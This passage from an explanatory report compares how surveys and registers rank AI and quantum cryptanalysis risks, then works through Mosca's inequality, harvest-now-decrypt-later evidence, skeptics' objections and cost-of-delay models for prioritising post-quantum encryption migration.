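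All three rank higher over the longer period, but none reaches the top half. Respondents under 30 differ, ranking biological, chemical and nuclear hazards tenth over ten years, but there were only 139 of them, and the nuclear component may account for much of their concern.

Space weather ranks lower. Eruptions on the sun can cause geomagnetic storms, which disturb the Earth's magnetic field and can damage power grids and satellites. The Forum groups these storms with earthquakes, volcanoes, tsunamis and asteroid strikes. That category came 32nd over two years and 33rd over ten, and was the only broadly environmental risk outside the ten-year top ten. It ranked lower over ten years because respondents expected other risks to worsen by more. The absolute risk of a storm doesn't fall, since one is more likely to happen in ten years than in two.

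The UK register treats these threats differently from the Forum. Its 2025 edition gives severe space weather its own entry, and its 2026 edition gives a pandemic some of its highest scores, although the Forum's respondents ranked infectious diseases 27th. UK officials score one defined scenario, whereas the Forum's respondents compare a loosely defined threat with wars and trade disputes that are already under way.

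### Official bodies seldom give a rank

The UK government doesn't provide an official ranking of AI against quantum cryptanalysis that a committee could use instead of opinion surveys. Its register scores neither technology in its own right, although either could contribute to a cyberattack that the register does score.

Financial authorities tend to study one weakness at a time. The Financial Stability Board's finding about the small number of generative AI suppliers gives a bank's committee a reason to examine the bank's own suppliers, but no way to decide whether to do that before replacing encryption.

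AI is also becoming harder to rank in companies' own risk registers, as companies split it across entries. Pogorelec reports that in a 2025 Gartner survey of 225 senior risk and assurance leaders, 54% said their organizations recorded AI both as a separate risk and within other entries. The share that recorded it only as a separate risk fell from 36% to 23% in a year. Splitting AI up this way probably describes the risk better, since an agent with access to payments and a biased hiring tool need different owners.

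### Why AI comes high and quantum comes low

The time horizon explains part of the pattern. In the Forum's survey, AI ranks 25 places higher over ten years than over two. The Forum suggests that respondents see AI's harms as still distant, or count them as part of other risks such as misinformation and war. The long horizon also seems to have lowered climate change in European auditors' rankings, where it fell from eighth to tenth. IFACI quotes a participant who blames uncertain policy and a timescale that is too long for boardrooms.

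But a longer horizon does little to raise quantum's ranking. Frontier technologies rise only eight places over ten years, and NC State's 3% comes from a ten-year question. Expert estimates place the quantum threat in the UK's top likelihood band over ten years, so it should rank higher than 11th out of 12 if the horizon were the only thing holding it back. AI, meanwhile, ranks high among companies that are looking only one year ahead.

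Visible events have a clearer effect on rankings. According to HCAMag's *What are the top emerging risks for businesses today?* (2026), AI discovery of software flaws entered Gartner's list in first place in the second quarter of 2026, after reports of AI-driven attacks. Energy supply shocks entered in second place after the conflict in the Middle East. In the Institute of Internal Auditors' *North America Risk in Focus 2026*, the share of audit leaders who put geopolitical uncertainty in their top five risks rose from 26% to 45% in a year.

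Quantum cryptanalysis has produced no comparable event, but events don't fully explain the rankings. Allianz attributes AI's jump mainly to companies adopting it faster than they could govern it, which is a growing exposure rather than a single disaster. Infectious diseases stayed 27th in the Forum's two-year ranking for a second year, even though everyone who answered had recently lived through Covid-19.

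People also tend to rank **the risks they are responsible for** higher. In NC State's survey, heads of human resources put the availability of workers first. Energy companies and utilities put climate change and sustainability requirements first, which did not reach the top five in any other industry. Chief risk officers and heads of audit ranked regulatory change highly, while chief executives and chief operating officers left it out of their top five. New risks from AI came first in Australia and New Zealand, but 83% of the respondents there worked in government or mining, so the result may reflect those sectors more than the region.

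Ownership does not seem to be the main reason for quantum's low rank, because most security chiefs also left it out of their top three. Only 3% of the 1,540 respondents chose it, or about 46 people, and the sample included 115 chief information security officers. Even if all 46 were security chiefs, they would make up less than half of that group. Some of the others may have counted quantum under "security and privacy", which was on the same list and drew 40%.

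Whether organizers offer an item has the largest effect on its ranking. AI appeared only in a handful of write-in answers in Risk.net's 2025 poll, and a year later it ranked fifth as its own category. Concern about AI had also grown, since it jumped from tenth to second in Allianz's ranking, which had included it since at least 2021. NC State's survey had no quantum item among its 28 near-term risks, so respondents convinced that a company should start replacing its encryption this year had nowhere to record that.

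Quantum was on the ten-year list, so omission can't explain its 3%. The limit of three choices can't explain it alone either, since 12 themes picked at random would average 25% each. Most executives evidently considered quantum a smaller strategic issue than talent, supply chains or geopolitics, and that judgment deserves some weight. But they were choosing themes that would shape their business, not estimating how likely a CRQC is or how long the replacement work would take. Judging by these surveys, quantum ranks low partly because organizers merge or omit it, and partly because executives see it as a technical problem for someone else to handle.

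### How quickly the ranks change

AI ranked 11th, 12th, 14th, 12th, 10th and 2nd in the Allianz surveys from 2021 to 2026. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and AI fell two places in the next edition. A company that relied on the ranking to decide when AI mattered would have waited more than three years after that release, then seen AI jump from 10th to 2nd in a single edition. This resembles the pattern Jones and Baumgartner found in government budgets, where most changes are small and a few are very large.

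Gartner's list changes faster. AI-enhanced attacks ranked first for three quarters in a row in 2024 (Gartner, 2024). Low economic growth ranked first in the third quarter of 2025 (Gartner, 2025) and again in the fourth (Gartner, 2026), but was out of the top five a quarter later. Information integrity, the risk of acting on unreliable data, replaced low growth in first place, then fell to fourth and later dropped out of the top five.

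By November, only one of the top five risks on Gartner's first-quarter list for 2026, the shortage of AI skills, was still on the list for the third quarter. The dangers can't have changed that quickly. Some of the movement probably comes from new items that Gartner adds, and some from a changing sample, which grew from 184 people in the third quarter of 2025 to 367 in the fourth.

Small gaps between scores can also produce large differences in rank. NC State's respondents rated near-term risks from 1 to 5, and the third-ranked risk averaged 3.06 while AI, ranked sixth, averaged 3.04. If individual answers varied by about a point, which is common on such a scale, each average would have a sampling error of roughly 0.025, so AI could have ranked third with a slightly different group of executives. AI's average rose from 2.96 the year before, which is better evidence of growing concern than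 its rank.

The top of the Forum's ten-year ranking is steadier than the top of its two-year ranking. Extreme weather and biodiversity loss stayed first and second over ten years in 2026, and AI moved up only one place, although crime and illicit economic activity fell 14 places in a year. In the two-year ranking, economic confrontation between countries rose eight places to first. It came 19th over ten years, so respondents apparently expected the threat to fade. The balance between kinds of risk has changed more gradually. The World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026) notes that each top ten contained one technological risk in 2022. In 2026 there were two in the two-year list and three in the ten-year list.

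A ranking is therefore a poor basis for funding slow work. Gartner would publish about 40 editions during a ten-year replacement of encryption, and the project would have to keep its funding through every edition in which quantum did not appear. A ranking is more useful for checking a risk register, provided the committee first finds out which category the organizers put each risk in.

High ranks don't guarantee much action either. In IIA South Africa's *Cyber leads Africa's risk agenda, but audit coverage still trails exposure* (2026), 73% of 816 audit leaders across Africa put cybersecurity among their organization's five biggest risks, and 67% made it an audit priority, but fewer than a quarter reported full audit coverage of it. An audit may cover only one part of the problem, such as passwords, without checking which systems depend on encryption that will need replacing.

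Urgent risks also push slow ones aside, an effect that the IIA's *Risk in Focus* results for 2026/2027 call risk displacement. The Chartered IIA finds that many audit plans still focus on familiar topics such as fraud and financial reporting, while external risks that are harder to audit get less attention. Quantum attacks are hard to audit because auditors have no past cases to sample, as they do with expense fraud. They could still check whether the company has a list of the encryption it uses, which doesn't require forecasting when a CRQC will arrive.

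## Why act before the threat exists?

A company that has listed the encryption it uses still has to decide when to replace it. For some data, waiting until somebody builds a codebreaking machine will be too late. An eavesdropper can copy an encrypted message today and read it once the encryption can be broken, and the sender can't recall the copy or strengthen its encryption. This practice, called "harvest now, decrypt later", is the best reason for institutions to spend money on a threat before the technology behind it exists.

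### Mosca's inequality

The usual form of the argument comes from a short note, *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* (Mosca, 2015), which uses three lengths of time. The secrecy time, X, is how long the data must stay secret. The migration time, Y, is how long it takes to replace the encryption. The collapse time, Z, is how long it will be until a quantum computer "or some other method" breaks the encryption now in use.

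An institution that starts replacing its encryption today and finishes in Y years will send its last message under the old encryption just before it finishes. That message must stay secret for another X years, until X + Y years from now. If the old encryption breaks in Z years and X + Y > Z, anyone who kept a copy can read the message while it still needs to be secret.

Suppose data must stay secret for ten years (X), migration to new encryption takes five (Y), and the current encryption breaks after 12 (Z). Messages sent in the first two years stay secret long enough, but those sent in years 3, 4 and 5, before the migration is finished, are exposed. Those three years are the amount by which X + Y exceeds Z.

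If the data must stay secret for 15 years instead, a message sent today will still need to be secret when its encryption can be broken. The same is true of everything the institution sent in the past three years, and migration cannot protect those messages. Bouke (2026), in *A Global Readiness and Sovereignty Capability Model for Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration*, expresses the same rule as a deadline for each item of data, which is the date the machine arrives minus the time the item must stay secret. Bouke argues that this deadline has already passed for the longest-lived secrets.

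Migration is still worthwhile after a missed deadline because it protects the messages an institution has yet to send, though it can't protect those already sent.

### Replacing the date with odds

Nobody knows Z, the time until a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) exists, so a committee has to work with probabilities. In Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, 26 experts put the chance of a CRQC at 28 to 49% within ten years and 51 to 70% within fifteen. The panel is small, and Mosca runs a company that works on post-quantum security, but most institutions use these figures.

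Each range shows two averages of the same expert answers, not a margin of error. Experts chose a band of likelihood, and the middle band ran from 30% to 70%. As Mosca and Piani (2024) explained in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024*, the higher average comes from reading each answer near the top of its band, and the lower one from reading it more cautiously.

A message is exposed if the machine arrives before the message stops mattering. Assuming today is the survey date, a message sent now that must stay secret for ten years has a 28 to 49% chance of exposure. If the same message is sent just before a five-year migration ends, it must stay secret until year 15, and the chance rises to 51 to 70%. Even a message that must stay secret for only five years has a 28 to 49% chance of exposure if sent at that point.

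These chances are not independent, because one machine would expose many messages together. On the lower reading, there is a 28% chance that the machine arrives within ten years and exposes all five years of ten-year secrets, a 23% chance that it arrives in years 11 to 15 and exposes only the later ones, and a 49% chance that it exposes none of them. On the higher reading, the three chances are 49%, 21% and 30%.

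If the committee waits five years before starting the same migration, it will send another five years of messages under the old encryption. The first of these will have a 51 to 70% chance of exposure, and later ones will have a higher chance. Avoiding that exposure makes early migration worthwhile for ten-year secrets. The benefit is much smaller for data that goes stale within two years, because a message sent today is exposed only if the machine arrives within that time.

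The odds are much worse for data that must stay secret for decades. In a review also titled *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, Ivezic (2026) reports that 92% of the experts thought a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) was at least as likely as not to exist within twenty years.

Mosca and Piani asked about RSA-2048, but most secure connections now agree on their keys with elliptic curves. Ivezic, a security consultant, reports estimates that breaking elliptic curves takes roughly half as many physical qubits as breaking RSA-2048. Shaw, in *Q Day Accelerated Timeline Across Wider Attack Surface*, also expects elliptic curves to be broken much earlier. Most of the 22 experts who gave a view on covert research thought it could shift the timeline by two years or more. The relevant Z is the date when the first hostile owner can use the machine, which may be before the public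 hears of it.

### The other method

The survey covers only quantum computers. Mosca's phrase "some other method" was easy to overlook until Anthropic and OpenAI made their announcement in December 2026. The companies noted that the weaknesses "have always existed", so old recordings would be as vulnerable as new ones.

Outsiders have tried to guess which algorithms are affected. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), thinks that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people believed, and that RSA might serve as a stopgap. He also infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a better quantum algorithm would be no great threat without a machine to run it on, and nobody has mentioned progress on one.

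This is one engineer's reading of a few public sentences. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly. The advice is consistent with the lack of evidence, because a cipher can be weaker than people thought and still be too strong to break today. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) notes that researchers expect the attacks to improve.

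Z is now the date of the first practical attack, whether by quantum or ordinary computers. Suppose the chance of a practical attack by ordinary computers within ten years is 10%, independent of the quantum threat. (The 10% is invented, since nobody has published an estimate.) The encryption survives ten years only if neither attack arrives. On the lower reading, that chance is 0.72 × 0.90, or about 65%, so the chance of exposure rises from 28% to 35%. On the higher reading, it rises from 49% to 54%. Estimates based only on quantum surveys are therefore somewhat too low.

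An institution can sometimes shorten Y, but it can't change Z, and X depends on the data. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish migrating their own systems several years from now, but have moved that up to the first half of 2027. They control most of their own software. A hospital that depends on the makers of its scanners and records systems can't move that fast, so it has to start sooner.

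### Secrets and signatures

The argument is much weaker for digital signatures. A recorded message can be read later, but nobody can forge a signature until the machine exists. If everyone has stopped accepting the old signatures by then, a forgery is useless. In Mosca's terms, the secrecy time is zero, so the danger arises only if Y > Z, meaning that the machine arrives before the migration ends.

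This lowers the odds considerably. In the 2024 survey, even the higher reading gave only a 14% chance of a CRQC within five years. The experts were more worried a year later, but the chance that a CRQC arrives during a five-year migration is still far below the 51 to 70% chance that one arrives in time to expose a ten-year secret sent at the end of it.

The current protocol for secure web connections uses a long-term key to prove a site's identity and a separate, temporary key to encrypt the traffic. Someone who broke the identity key in 2040 could then impersonate the site, if browsers still trusted that key, but couldn't use it to decrypt a conversation from 2026.

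In *Why Quantum Cryptanalysis is Bollocks*, a mailing-list thread about a skeptical talk of the same name, Farrell (2024) considered a codebreaking quantum computer very unlikely, but thought the potential damage was so great that institutions should still upgrade how they agree on keys. Farrell wished people would relax about signatures.

That advice fails for keys that nobody can replace, such as those fixed in a device's hardware to check its software updates. The migration time for such a device is the rest of its working life. A factory controller installed this year with a twenty-year life and a fixed RSA key has Y = 20, and most of the surveyed experts think a CRQC is at least as likely as not to exist by then. The buyer has to address this before the purchase, since the only later remedy is to replace the controller.

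The consequences could also be worse than a leak of past messages. The cr.yp.to blog (2016), written by the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein, describes attackers forging software updates and taking control of the computers that install them. A forged update can shut down a plant, for example.

Long-lived signed documents, such as deeds, fall in between. Once the machine exists, a forger could produce a convincing contract dated 2026. The owner of a genuine contract can guard against this by having it signed again with the new methods or by leaving a dated copy with a trusted party. Either will work if done before the machine exists.

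The December 2026 findings make waiting riskier. If Valsorda is right about elliptic curves, Z may be short for signatures too. He wants the new signature standard adopted as urgently as the new key-agreement standard.

### Whether anyone is harvesting

Mosca's inequality can show that a recorded message would become readable while its contents still matter, but not whether anyone recorded it. The evidence on recording consists of official warnings, past mass interception for other purposes, and estimates of what recording would cost.

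Agencies used to warn only that adversaries *may* be stockpiling encrypted data, but the NSA's advisory of December 2, 2026, which Tsai quotes, states that "Adversaries are already collecting encrypted information". The quoted passage does not name an adversary or give an example. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, reported the warning as one about data that adversaries could unlock once AI breakthroughs mature, although the advisory also gives quantum computing as a reason. The NSA is better placed than almost anyone to know whether foreign services do this, but it also wants people to upgrade their encryption, and it has published nothing that an outsider could check.

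Large-scale interception is well documented. *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks* (Blanco-Romero, Almenares Mendoza and colleagues, 2026) cites US collection under two surveillance provisions, Sections 215 and 702, and Russia's Yarovaya laws, which push the cost of collection onto internet providers. These programs show that states collect data in bulk, but they are weaker evidence that states keep encrypted traffic for decades in the hope of reading it. The Section 215 program, for example, gathered telephone records, which can be read without a quantum computer.

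A tap on a fiber cable sets off no alarm and leaves no trace, so a committee can infer very little from the lack of confirmed cases. For the same reason, a false claim that data is being harvested would be very hard to disprove.

Cost is easier to assess. Blanco-Romero and colleagues estimate that storing 1% of the world's broadband traffic would cost about $1.1 billion a year at commercial cloud prices, and storing all of it about $107 billion. Because each year's traffic is added to what is already stored, ten years of the 1% sample would cost tens of billions of dollars. A state with its own tape archive would pay less. At about $5.25 a terabyte, the tape alone for a year of the 1% sample would cost about $460 million.

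A spy service that has chosen its target would need to store far less data. At the same cloud prices, archiving the data of an organization that sends a petabyte a year would cost about $12,000 a year. The cost of storage therefore does not protect anyone who interests an intelligence service.

To record traffic, an adversary needs access to it through a tap on the right cable, a cooperative internet provider or a presence in a data center. Blanco-Romero and colleagues call this access a substantial prerequisite and leave its cost out of their model. It may well be the main obstacle to harvesting, but nobody has estimated its cost, which varies greatly. A state can cheaply watch traffic on its own territory but might struggle to reach messages between two offices in another country.

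The study also gives a reason not to migrate last. The opening of a connection shows in clear text which method the two sides are using, so a harvester can throw away post-quantum traffic and keep the rest. As more organizations migrate, the same amount of storage covers a larger share of the traffic from those that haven't.

A committee can estimate the risk to a secret by multiplying three chances: that someone recorded the data, that the encryption fails in time, and that the owner of a machine would bother to decrypt it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an embassy's cables have a 90% chance of being recorded and a 90% chance of being worth decrypting to the machine's owner. For a ten-year secret sent today, the survey's 28 to 49% chance that the encryption fails in time becomes a 23 to 40% chance of exposure. If the corresponding figures for a furniture retailer are 5% and 20%, its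 chance of exposure is 0.3 to 0.5%. Both have the same X, Y and Z, so Mosca's inequality would produce the same answer for both.

### The skeptics' case

Farrell was answering a talk by Peter Gutmann, a computer scientist at the University of Auckland. In *Why Quantum Cryptanalysis is Bollocks*, Gutmann calls harvesting a "bogeyman" and argues that quantum computers have never factored a number in any meaningful sense. *A load of old…* (2025), a post on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, discusses the talk sympathetically.

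Gutmann and Neuhaus (2025) review the record of quantum factorisation in *Replication of Quantum Factorisation Records with an 8-bit Home Computer*. A group at IBM factored 15 with Shor's algorithm in 2001. Others factored 21 in 2012, and an attempt to factor 35 failed in 2019. Both successes used a simplified version of the algorithm that relied on knowing the answer.

Researchers using a machine from the company D-Wave later announced that they had factored RSA-2048 numbers, but they had picked numbers whose two factors were only 2 or 6 apart. Anyone can factor such a number by taking a square root. For example, 323 is one less than 18 squared, so its factors are 17 and 19. Gutmann and Neuhaus wrote a program for a 1981 home computer, the VIC-20, that could factor all ten D-Wave numbers this way in about 17 seconds each. They also matched the records for factoring 15 and 21 with a dog that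 barked three times, since 3 is a factor of both.

The criticism of the demonstrations is sound, and a committee should ignore any headline about a quantum factoring record that doesn't explain how the number was chosen. It is more doubtful that the criticism also shows a CRQC is far off. Gutmann extrapolates from the two results and jokes that quantum machines will catch up with ordinary ones in about two thousand years. Bernstein (2025) replied that the same logic, applied seventy years ago, would have ruled out landing on the Moon. That is a fair reply to the extrapolation, but it isn't evidence that a CRQC will work, since many technologies with no early successes never had later ones.

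The better reply is that until error correction works, quantum computers can improve while the factoring record stays at 21. Shor's algorithm needs a very long run of operations, and on today's machines errors pile up and ruin the result. Ivezic reports that on Google's Willow chip, an error-corrected qubit survived more than twice as long as the best of the physical qubits it was built from. A graph of factoring records would not show that progress.

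Gutmann advises starting to worry when the quantum factoring record climbs steadily, as the record for ordinary computers has since 1990. If the quantum record rises the same way over decades, this would be an excellent trigger, and waiting for it would do no harm. If the record jumps from tiny numbers to RSA-2048 within a few years, the warning will come about a decade too late for an institution that must keep secrets for ten years and needs five years to migrate. The two sides disagree about which of these is more likely, and neither can settle it yet.

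Gutmann also argues that a working machine would decrypt very little. Each modern connection uses a fresh key, which an attacker has to break separately. A German government study, as Gutmann cites it, estimated that recovering one 2,048-bit key would take 100 days and €4 million in electricity. At that rate, a machine would recover fewer than four keys a year. Google's hypothetical machine, at a week per key, would recover about fifty, and one that just met the survey's definition of a CRQC would recover about 365. A 2017 estimate put the number of secure web connections at 7 trillion a year.

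Gutmann makes a similar point about existing computers. A national laboratory's supercomputer could in theory factor a 1,024-bit RSA key in about a year, but nobody Gutmann has asked has named a key worth that effort.

Most of this is right, so ordinary companies can expect that early quantum computers won't be used against them. The embassy can't, because a government might well pay €4 million to read a rival's instructions to its negotiators. An older connection method also uses one server key to protect every session, so breaking that key could expose years of traffic. Administrators can switch this method off without losing performance, according to Blanco-Romero and colleagues, and should do so whatever they think of quantum computers. The study found that changing keys during a remote-login session adds further protection. Decrypting a five-megabyte transfer then took 37 separate quantum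 computations instead of one, and the transfer used about 2% more data.

Gutmann adds that most keys worth attacking are elliptic-curve keys, a point missing from stories about RSA. This is correct, but it strengthens the case for acting early if quantum computers can break elliptic curves more easily than RSA, as recent estimates suggest.

Gutmann also objects that most data loses its value quickly, and asks who will care in thirty years about today's shopping orders, bank statements or sales strategies. Blanco-Romero and colleagues agree that data such as login cookies and casual messages may be able to wait. But they estimate that health records stay sensitive for 25 to 50 years, classified communications for more than 25, and financial audits for more than seven. So harvesting is a reason to upgrade some connections first, but it can't by itself justify replacing all of a company's public-key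 cryptography, and vendors who claim it does are overselling it.

Gutmann also doubts the replacements, because researchers have already broken nearly half of the candidates submitted to NIST's competition. The finished standards have survived so far, but Bouke notes that ML-KEM and ML-DSA both rely on lattice mathematics, so one advance could weaken both. Attackers can also collect data sent under the new encryption and hope for such an advance. The common precaution is to combine an old method with a new one, so that an attacker has to break both. Farrell recommended this hybrid approach for key agreement, and Gutmann mocks it as proof that its designers trust neither half. Given what happened to the old mathematics in December 2026, distrust of both halves looks reasonable.

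Even people who share much of Gutmann's skepticism see some reason to act. Hallam-Baker (2024), replying in the same *Why Quantum Cryptanalysis is Bollocks* thread, agreed that quantum computers are physics experiments and that anyone betting on them will probably lose money, but thought Gutmann had overstated his argument and put the chance of someone succeeding at 1% or more. If the chance is 1%, the embassy's risk is below 1%, which may still justify protecting its most sensitive cables, and the retailer's is close to zero.

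An attack that runs on ordinary computers would avoid the objections about physics. It could also weaken the objection about scarce machine time, because an agency could run it on as many computers as it could buy. The number of sessions the agency could decrypt would depend on the cost per key, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published.

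## How can a future threat be weighed against present ones?

Mosca's inequality shows whether an institution is late in replacing its encryption, but not whether that work should come before fixing a flaw that criminals are exploiting this month, because the calculation leaves out ordinary attackers. A committee could also use expected value, option value or cost of delay. These three rules sometimes give different results from Mosca's inequality, and from one another, on the same data.

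A hypothetical hospital group sends patient files and appointment bookings between its sites in separate data streams. The files must stay secret for 15 years and the bookings for one. A leak of either would cost the group $10 million. Each year's data is new, and an eavesdropper could record 90% of it. Ordinary criminals have a 1% chance per year of stealing the files and a 5% chance of stealing the bookings. The group could move either stream to post-quantum encryption within weeks for $3 million, mostly for new equipment. These figures are invented, but the group takes its estimates of the quantum threat from the lower reading of the expert survey, which gives a codebreaking quantum computer (CRQC) a 28% chance of arriving within ten years and a 51% chance within fifteen.

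### Deadlines and averages

To use Mosca's inequality, the group has to pick one date for the arrival of a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC). On the lower reading, the chance of a CRQC reaches 50% after 14.8 years. The files must stay secret for 15 years, so the group is already late. If they had to stay secret for only 14 years, the group would be in time, although the chance of exposure would fall only from 51% to about 46%. The bookings pass easily, and they would pass just as easily if a leak would cost $10 billion, because the inequality doesn't include the size of the loss.

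Official deadlines have a similar problem. *GAUGE* (2026), a framework for measuring cryptographic strength, examines the 2035 date after which NIST proposes to disallow vulnerable encryption.

Allowing three years for migration, the estimated chance of exposure is about 18% for data that must stay secret for five years and 83% for data that must stay secret for thirty. Anyone who plans around a single date accepts more than four times as much risk for the longer-lived data. Both estimates are based on arrival odds well below the survey's, which pass 50% by 2040, so the difference between the estimates is more informative than either one.

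Under an expected-value rule, the group multiplies each possible loss by its chance and compares the result with the cost of preventing the loss. An eavesdropper can record $9 million worth of files a year, and each year's batch has a 51% chance of exposure, so the expected loss is about $4.6 million a year. Switching the files pays for itself in the first year.

Whether the group should switch now to protect its bookings depends on how far ahead it looks. Suppose that if a CRQC appears, the group loses one year's recorded bookings, worth $9 million, and then switches. Over ten years, the chance of this is 28%, so the expected loss is $2.5 million, which is less than the cost of switching. Over fifteen years, the expected loss is $4.6 million, which is more than the cost of switching, so the group should switch now.

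Unlike Mosca's inequality, expected value also works for ordinary theft. A 5% yearly chance of losing $10 million is an average loss of $500,000 a year, which the group can compare with the quantum figures. But this calculation only compares buying today with never buying, and the group could also buy later.

### Two things that nobody can undo

Economists worked out the value of that third choice in the 1970s. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop wild land when development is irreversible and people will know more about its benefits later. They showed that keeping the land has an extra value, because the owner can still choose either way after learning more. Claude Henry (1974) showed that a planner who replaces uncertain outcomes with their averages will make irreversible choices too readily. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to companies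 in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm that invests gives up the option to wait, so it should commit only when the project is worth clearly more than it costs.

In the bookings example, the group earns $150,000 at 5% interest if it keeps its $3 million for another year. The chance of a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) arriving in that year is about 0.4%, so the delay costs at most $36,000 on average. The group should therefore wait, even though the fifteen-year comparison favored buying now. In the meantime, it may also learn that its supplier will include the new encryption in a routine upgrade, for example.

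For the files, waiting a year saves the same $150,000 but exposes another batch, with an average loss of more than $4 million. The standard argument for option value includes one reason to wait, which is that the group can't recover money spent on the wrong equipment. It omits a reason to hurry, which is that the group also can't make a recorded file secret again.

Simon Baradziej's *The cost of waiting* (2026) compares Mosca's inequality, expected value, option models and risk scoring. The independent researcher Animesh Shaw summarizes its findings in *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration* (2026). Baradziej traces the models' conflicting advice to three choices: how they represent the arrival of a cryptographically relevant quantum computer, what discount rate they use, and whether they count interception as a harm today or only when somebody decrypts the data. An analyst who counts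 the harm only at decryption, perhaps fifteen years away, and discounts it heavily will nearly always recommend waiting. Baradziej argues that when someone is recording the traffic, waiting loses the value that an option is supposed to preserve.

The same assumption is easy to miss in models of ordinary security spending. In *Information sharing and deferral option in cybersecurity investment*, a firm can invest at once, postpone the decision or do nothing. If an attack comes, postponing brings a smaller benefit than investing at once, but the analysis assumes that this benefit still covers the cost. That is reasonable for a firewall installed a little late, but not for encryption on a line that someone is already recording.

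Institutions therefore do best to treat waiting as a decision they will revisit. *GAUGE* shows that, under its assumptions, the best policy is to wait until the estimated odds of a CRQC cross a threshold and then migrate. The threshold depends on the cost of migration and on how long the data must stay secret. If the arrival date is known exactly, the rule reduces to Mosca's inequality. Rosas-Bustos, Pecen and colleagues similarly propose updating migration advice as evidence arrives, so that an institution retires an algorithm before its security margin falls below a limit set for each asset.

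### Pricing another year of delay

Shaw's model measures both threats in dollars lost for each further year of inaction.

The ordinary part is the yearly chance that a criminal steals the data, multiplied by the loss. That is $100,000 a year for the files (1% of $10 million) and $500,000 a year for the bookings.

The quantum part is the loss that another year of old encryption locks in:

quantum cost of delay = loss × yearly turnover × recordable share × I

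Turnover is the share of the data's value that is new each year, which is 100% here. I is the chance that a CRQC arrives while the data still matters and before an ordinary criminal has taken it. The last condition stops the model from counting the same theft twice, since a quantum computer in 2038 can't expose data that a criminal already leaked in 2030.

To find I, Shaw needs the chance that a CRQC will exist by any given year, but the survey supplies figures for only ten and fifteen years. Shaw draws a curve through both points, using a Weibull distribution, which engineers often use for the lifetimes of machine parts:

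F(t) = 1 − exp(−(t/α)^β)

F(t) is the chance of arrival within t years. The lower survey figures give α = 17.90 and β = 1.912, and the higher ones give α = 13.18 and β = 1.433. Because both values of β are above 1, the chance of arrival in a given year, if it hasn't happened yet, rises over time. Shaw calls the slower curve "pessimistic" about quantum computing, but slower progress is good news for a hospital. Both curves are extrapolations beyond fifteen years.

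Calculating I exactly takes an integral, but two bounds are enough for most purposes. The upper bound is F(L), where L is the number of years the data must stay secret. The lower bound is F(L) multiplied by the chance that no criminal takes the data in that time. For the files, F(15) is 51%, and the chance of no ordinary theft in 15 years, at 1% a year, is 86%. Multiplying $9 million by 51% gives an upper bound of about $4.6 million a year, and multiplying that by 86% gives a lower bound of about $4.0 million. The integral gives about $4.2 million.

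For the bookings, F(1) is 0.4%, so the quantum part is at most about $36,000 a year. Counting only ordinary theft, the bookings rank first, at $500,000 a year against $100,000 for the files. Adding the quantum part puts the files first, at about $4.3 million a year against at most $536,000 for the bookings.

| Rule | Patient files | Bookings |
|---|---|---|
| Mosca's inequality, with a CRQC in 14.8 years | Switch now | No action needed yet |
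| Expected value, buying now or never, over 15 years | Switch now | Switch now |
| Option value, with 5% interest | Switch now | Wait |
| Cost of delay | About $4.3 million a year | At most $536,000 a year, nearly all from ordinary theft |

The order stays the same on the faster curve, where the quantum part is $5.4 to 6.3 million for the files and at most about $216,000 for the bookings. Discounting matters more. Shaw proves that a discount rate has the same effect as an equal rise in the yearly chance of ordinary theft. A rate of 5% cuts the files' quantum part from $4.2 million to about $2.7 million.

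Shaw also proves that each asset has a break-even rate of ordinary theft, below which the quantum threat is the larger of the two. This rate doesn't depend on the asset's value. For the files it is about 14% a year, so the quantum threat is larger unless criminals are very active. For the bookings it is under 0.4%, far below the actual rate of 5%, so ordinary theft is the larger threat.

### From a price to an order of work

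The problem that does the most harm per year should not always be fixed first, because some fixes take longer than others. If one team handles the problems one at a time, and each does a constant amount of harm per year until it is fixed, total harm is lowest when the team divides each problem's yearly harm by the time its fix takes and starts with the highest result. Operations researchers have known this since 1956 and call it Smith's rule.

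Suppose the hospital's engineers need three years to replace the files' encryption, but only one month to close the hole that gives criminals a 5% chance of reaching the bookings. The quantum risk to the files costs $4.2 million a year, or $1.4 million for each year of work. The hole costs $500,000 a year, but closing it takes only a month, so it comes to $6 million for each year of work and goes first. Delaying the files by a month costs about $350,000, while leaving the hole open for three years would cost $1.5 million.

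For a committee with a mixed backlog, the model's most useful result is that short fixes for active threats will usually rank above a long migration, even a very valuable one. But the rule as stated assumes a fixed list of jobs. If new short fixes keep arriving, as they do on CISA's list, a team that applies the rule one job at a time might never start the migration.

Shaw tested the approach on simulated backlogs in which every job took one year of a team's time. Working from a single list ranked by cost of delay kept losses within 5 to 10% of the minimum. Finishing all the ordinary fixes before any quantum work, or the reverse, led to losses 27 to 150% above the minimum. These losses come from Shaw's own model, so the test can't show that real organizations would save as much.

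### Four public systems

Shaw then applied the model to four pieces of public software, inferring the inputs from their documentation. The table uses the faster arrival curve.

| System | Purpose | Median secrecy period | Pairs of assets that changed order | Reordering compared with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOSIP | National identity | 50 years | 5 of 36 | 1.36 |
| OpenMRS | Medical records | 20 years | 6 of 45 | 0.41 |
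| Apache Fineract | Banking | 10 years | 0 of 36 | 0.46 |
| Online Boutique | Demonstration shop | 4 years | 2 of 21 | 0.14 |

The last column compares how much the list's order changes when the quantum part is added with how much it would change from ordinary disagreement between analysts, who would fill in the same form slightly differently. Shaw estimated the effect of that disagreement by varying the inputs at random. A figure above 1 means that adding the quantum part changed the order more than the disagreement would, which is true only for the identity system.

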